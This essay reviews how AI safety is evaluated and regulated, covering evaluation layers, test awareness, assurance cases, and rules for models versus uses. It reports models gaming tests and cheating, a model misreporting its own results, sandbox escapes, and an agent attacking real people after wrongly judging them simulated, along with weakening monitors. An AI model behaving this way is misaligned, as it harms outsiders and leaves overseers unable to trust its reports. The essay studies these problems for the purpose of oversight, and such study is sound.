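| Monitoring in use: record wrong prescriptions for a year | Whether patients get wrong doses, including for reasons nobody thought to test | Errors that nobody reports, and what caused the others |

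Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000. A study of 500 people would have only a 5% chance of including even one case, while a service with ten million users would have about 1,000. But if the same harm also happens to one person in 1,000 for other reasons, there would be another 10,000 cases among those users. Monitoring could not easily detect the 1,000 cases caused by the chatbot without a similar group of people who did not use it, and it would find harm only after the harm had begun.

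The Swedish breast-screening trial avoided several of these problems by randomly assigning women in ordinary screening. Few developers of language models could run such a trial, because it takes years and they would have replaced the model long before it ended.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Each can catch problems the others miss. But they mainly measure how the model behaves, so OpenAI would need other methods to find out whether a doctor who relies on the model becomes less careful.

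### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes three layers of evaluation, each of which adds more context. The paper draws on Leveson's work on safety engineering. The table follows its example of misinformation.

| Layer | What evaluators examine | Question about misinformation |
|---|---|---|
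| Capability | The model, its training data and its filters | How often does it produce false statements? |
| Human interaction | People using the system for a purpose | Do people believe the statements, and do labels help? |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the environment | Does public trust in the news fall? |

A poor result in one layer does not always lead to harm in the next. A model that makes many factual errors may mislead few people if its users are writing fiction, or if the application clearly labels the model's output. An effect too small to notice in one conversation may still matter when millions of people have similar conversations. For example, if everyone asks the same model for ideas, each person may get a good idea while the population's ideas become more alike.

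Evaluators can work on all three layers at once rather than in stages. Some methods belong to two layers. For example, when testers try to make a model do something harmful, they learn both what it can do and how much effort a malicious person would need.

Weidinger and colleagues collected every safety evaluation of generative AI they knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most tested capabilities, and few assessed human interaction or systemic impact. Even the capability tests covered a narrow range. Three-quarters of all the evaluations were for text, four evaluations were for audio and none were for video. Of 83 evaluations of how models represent different groups of people, 17% dealt with binary gender and occupation, while age, religion and disability got little attention.

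The imbalance exists partly because a developer can rerun a benchmark on every new model within hours, but has to recruit people again for each new study. ChatGPT was also less than a year old at the time, so researchers had had little time to observe its effects on society. Weidinger and colleagues counted only methods that someone had already applied to generative AI, which would exclude many established ways of studying labour markets or the news. The balance may well have shifted since then.

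Their capability layer combines what a model can do with what it tends to do, and the two now need to be separated. A model's ability to break out of a sandbox is fairly stable from one test to the next if testers elicit it properly, but its tendency to try can depend on how it interprets the situation.

### Tests as part of the system

A test supplies instructions, files and tools, and a model can react to signs that they are artificial. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports on its pre-release testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one such test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

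That figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of runs. Cheema distinguishes evaluation awareness (recognising a test) from evaluation invariance (behaving the same way whether or not one believes it is a test). If a driver notices every speed camera but always keeps to the limit, the cameras still record the driver's normal speed. Anthropic's figure of 43% for the same model is stricter because it counts only cases where this awareness influenced a choice. It does not show whether that choice was better or worse than the one the model would otherwise have made.

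*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six behaved worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave better in a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. For instance, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a warning it would otherwise obey.

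Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming a purpose for the test did. Naming the correct purpose shifted the results substantially in one direction, and naming a wrong one shifted them in the opposite direction.

A smaller experiment suggests that the effect varies between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as tentative. It took a couple of days and used a single task for this comparison. The finding is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the added line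 also hinted at the benchmark's purpose.

The rate of bad behaviour measured in a test describes how a model behaves in that test. Anyone who wants to apply that rate to a hospital or a bank needs to know how much the model's behaviour differs between the test and that setting, and OpenAI has begun tracking this difference directly. Making tests harder to distinguish from real use would help for a while, but a test realistic enough to fool a capable agent may also give it real opportunities to do harm.

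This has already happened in AISI's hacking exercise, where Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

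Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought it was in a simulation. That seems right, since a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation during a test could make the same mistake in a hospital. A laboratory that tests agents also needs its own safeguards, and could use a method such as STPA to look for ways a test might affect outsiders.

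Monitoring in real use matters more because tests are unreliable, but it has weaknesses too. The monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Human readers can be misled as well. When an automatic grader flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, peralice read the model's explanations and at first suspected a bug in the grader, then found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

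### What the International AI Safety Report means by "safety"

The first full *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025. Its 96 contributors included a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. Within about a week, Dobbe (2025) replied in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that the report had confused safety with the reliability of models.

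The report's glossary defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". It defined a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as an interface or content filters, and left out the people who use it. Dobbe objects that this boundary hides possible remedies. An analyst who leaves out the users is unlikely to consider training staff, changing a procedure or banning a use.

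He gives two examples to show that reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A face recognition system can work perfectly and still help a government persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet aviation uses them safely, because new measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes.

Dobbe also criticises how the report described harm from malfunctions. The report pointed out that serious risks can arise even when users mean no harm. But developers can foresee known malfunctions, so Dobbe thinks they and the organisations that deploy AI should prevent the harm rather than leave ordinary users to spot the fault.

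Dobbe's criticism of the glossary is fair, though he acknowledges that its definition of safety also mentions malicious use and high-stakes settings, which concern more than the output. The report also recommended system safety methods in its chapter on managing risk. Dobbe complains that the executive summary, the part busy officials read, leaves out this advice.

He also calls safe general-purpose AI "an oxymoron". Software has no physical limits to stop designers from adding functions, so eventually nobody understands what it should do, or even what it should not do. Leveson calls this the curse of flexibility. A model meant for every purpose is the extreme case, because nobody can write down its safety requirements.

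The conclusion follows if "safe" means safe in every use. It does not rule out using a general-purpose model safely for one job, where people can write the requirements. Dobbe suggests that simpler models will often be better for safety-critical work. The doctors' practice could follow this advice by using ordinary software to pick out the drug names and doses, and the model to summarise the rest. The advice is harder to accept where the simpler tool does the job much worse, since what it misses also harms patients.

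### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call on developers and regulators to use such cases for AI. They argue that testing is not enough, and that engineers must also know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties that matter.

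Nobody can yet give that account of the inside of a large model, so Bloomfield and Rushby would treat the model as an untrusted component and put checks around it, preferably in ordinary software that engineers fully understand. In a simplified, invented case for the doctors' practice, the main claim is that summaries will lead to a wrong dose no more than once in 50,000 letters.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
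|---|---|---|
| The model leaves out a change of dose in at most one letter in 200 | A benchmark of the practice's own past letters | The supplier updates the model |
| Software that looks for doses in the original letter catches 98% of these omissions | Tests with omissions added on purpose | Letters in a format the software cannot read |
| A pharmacist catches 90% of the rest | A trial during normal working hours | The pharmacist gets busier or more trusting |

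Multiplying the three failure rates gives one wrong dose in 100,000 letters, half the rate the claim allows. But this assumes that the checks fail independently. If one in ten of the model's omissions came from a badly scanned page that the software couldn't read either, the software would miss about 12% of omissions instead of 2%, and the rate would rise to one wrong dose in 17,000 letters. The practice would not meet its own claim, although every part had passed its test.

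Writing out the argument lets others see the assumption and challenge it, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. The people who write an assurance case usually want approval, so they may look harder for support than for flaws. An assurance case can also be about a model alone. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University criticises safety cases associated with AISI that argue a model is incapable of causing large-scale harm. It proposes starting from a harm in the world and working back to whatever contributes to it, as an analyst using STPA does.

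Bloomfield and Rushby observe that as AI takes over more of a system, people tend to move from asking whether they are using AI safely to asking whether the AI is safe. In a self-driving car, conventional engineering surrounds the AI and can keep it within limits. Some agents, by contrast, consist of little more than a language model with access to a computer. Engineers find it hard even to specify a correct result for these agents, so they try to make the model itself trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is the wrong response because they regard aligning an opaque model as intractable.

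"Intractable" is too strong if it means that training cannot make a large difference, since Mythos 5.2 left its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5. The word is more defensible as a claim that nobody can show the remaining risk is low enough to do without other protection.

Their remedy has a similar difficulty. They accept that checking an AI's work will often take more AI, and ask for checkers that are different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. AISI's findings suggest that such checkers are becoming harder to build for the most capable agents. External checks therefore work best on narrow questions that a simple program can answer even when the model is very complicated, such as whether a summary includes every dose in the letter.

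### Rules for models and rules for uses

Lawmakers can attach a duty to a model, regardless of how people use it, or to a particular use. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Rule for the model | Rule for the use |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The supplier must test for missing doses before selling the model | The practice must compare each changed prescription with the hospital's letter |
| Who has to comply | A few developers | Thousands of practices |
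| What it could miss | A practice where nobody reads the letters any more | An agent that does damage during the developer's own tests |

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, combines the two approaches. It bans some uses and sets testing requirements for AI systems according to their risk. It also covers general-purpose models, for which officials, companies and others have negotiated a code of practice on systemic risk.

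Regulating systems rather than models leaves open who checks compliance. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Act largely relies on companies to evaluate their own high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The main exception is AI that is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs outside evaluation. The Boeing 737 MAX is a reason to worry about self-evaluation, although an outside evaluator without access to what Boeing knew might have missed the same faults.

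Dobbe has a different worry, that the Act relies heavily on product safety standards. These suit a toaster, which works much the same way in every kitchen. A standard for a general-purpose model would mostly cover technical features that are the same everywhere and leave out the arrangements that differ between a school and a hospital. He also noted that the groups drafting the code of practice in early 2025 had separated technical measures from organisational ones, which makes it easy to overlook how the two interact.

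Risk frameworks in Europe and the United States also call for a human fallback, a person who can step in for the AI. The Tempe crash suggests that, besides requiring this person to be present, such a rule should specify how much time they have to respond, how many decisions they must check and how they keep in practice.

### The case for rules on models

Few companies can train the most capable models, so a regulator can supervise those companies closely. Suppose it can carry out 1,000 inspections a year, and ten developers supply models to 50,000 organisations. It could inspect every developer 100 times a year, but inspecting every organisation once would take 50 years.

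Developers also know most about how their models fail, and correcting a fault in the model protects every customer who gets the new version. Supporters of model rules add that limits on training and release can prevent misuse that nobody could stop later. Criminals will ignore a requirement to write an assurance case, and rules for responsible users do not stop someone who has downloaded a model and removed its refusals.

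In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby wanted regulation to target "the deployed system and its application context". A law that applied only to products in use would not have covered the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because the attack came from a test inside OpenAI. The laboratory, its sandbox and its staff were also a system, but a regulator could oversee that system only through the developer, and would need to do so before the model had any application.

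### The case against

Critics say that limits on models hold back harmless uses, scientific research and competition, while doing little to prevent harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay accepts many of these criticisms. Its main objection is that every company can reduce the hazards in its own component without reducing harm to people, because much of that harm comes from how components interact.

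The essay compares this to Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people when it struck the American Gulf Coast in 2005. Attention centred on the levees that broke, and the authorities built a flood control system costing $14.5 billion. The essay argues that weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure also contributed to the deaths. This is a good reason to look beyond the levees, but it doesn't show that rebuilding them was the wrong priority. To show that, someone would have to estimate how many lives the same money could have saved through evacuation or better hospitals.

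Chatbots are a more direct example. Developers train models to refuse certain content, but the effect of this training wears off in the very long conversations some users have. Tests that use only short exchanges would miss the problem. A developer can fix it once somebody notices, so the case supports studying real use more than it supports leaving the model alone.

The essay also questions whether companies can judge risks to the public by themselves, because they lack independence and their routines tend to filter out unwelcome information. Other scholars reply that governments have no realistic alternative to relying on them, because companies have most of the expertise and money. Because both points could be correct, the essay proposes bringing in outside experts and building shared testing facilities. Under its proposal, organisations that deploy AI would be responsible for assessing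 their own uses of it, but not for assessing risks to society as a whole, which a single hospital or shop cannot see.

### Dividing the duties

Car makers already work under a rule that combines the two approaches. They must allow for what lawyers call "ordinary abuse", the ways people can be expected to misuse a car even if the manual forbids it. The manufacturer bears the duty, but its requirements depend on how people drive. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could not escape responsibility by telling doctors to check every summary if it could foresee that many would stop checking.

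The doctors' practice would still need information that only the supplier has. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to give customers access to their safety evidence and a way to connect outside checks. Model cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and limits, could then become part of an assurance case for each use. A small practice might use a standard case written for similar practices and check only the parts that depend on its own staff and letters.

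Updates are the hardest part to arrange. In the invented case above, the evidence about missing doses applies to one version of the model, and the supplier may replace that version every few months. The new version may be better on average and still fail on letters the old one handled well. The practice could rerun its benchmark fairly easily, but only if the supplier announced the change in advance and kept the old version running until the practice had finished.
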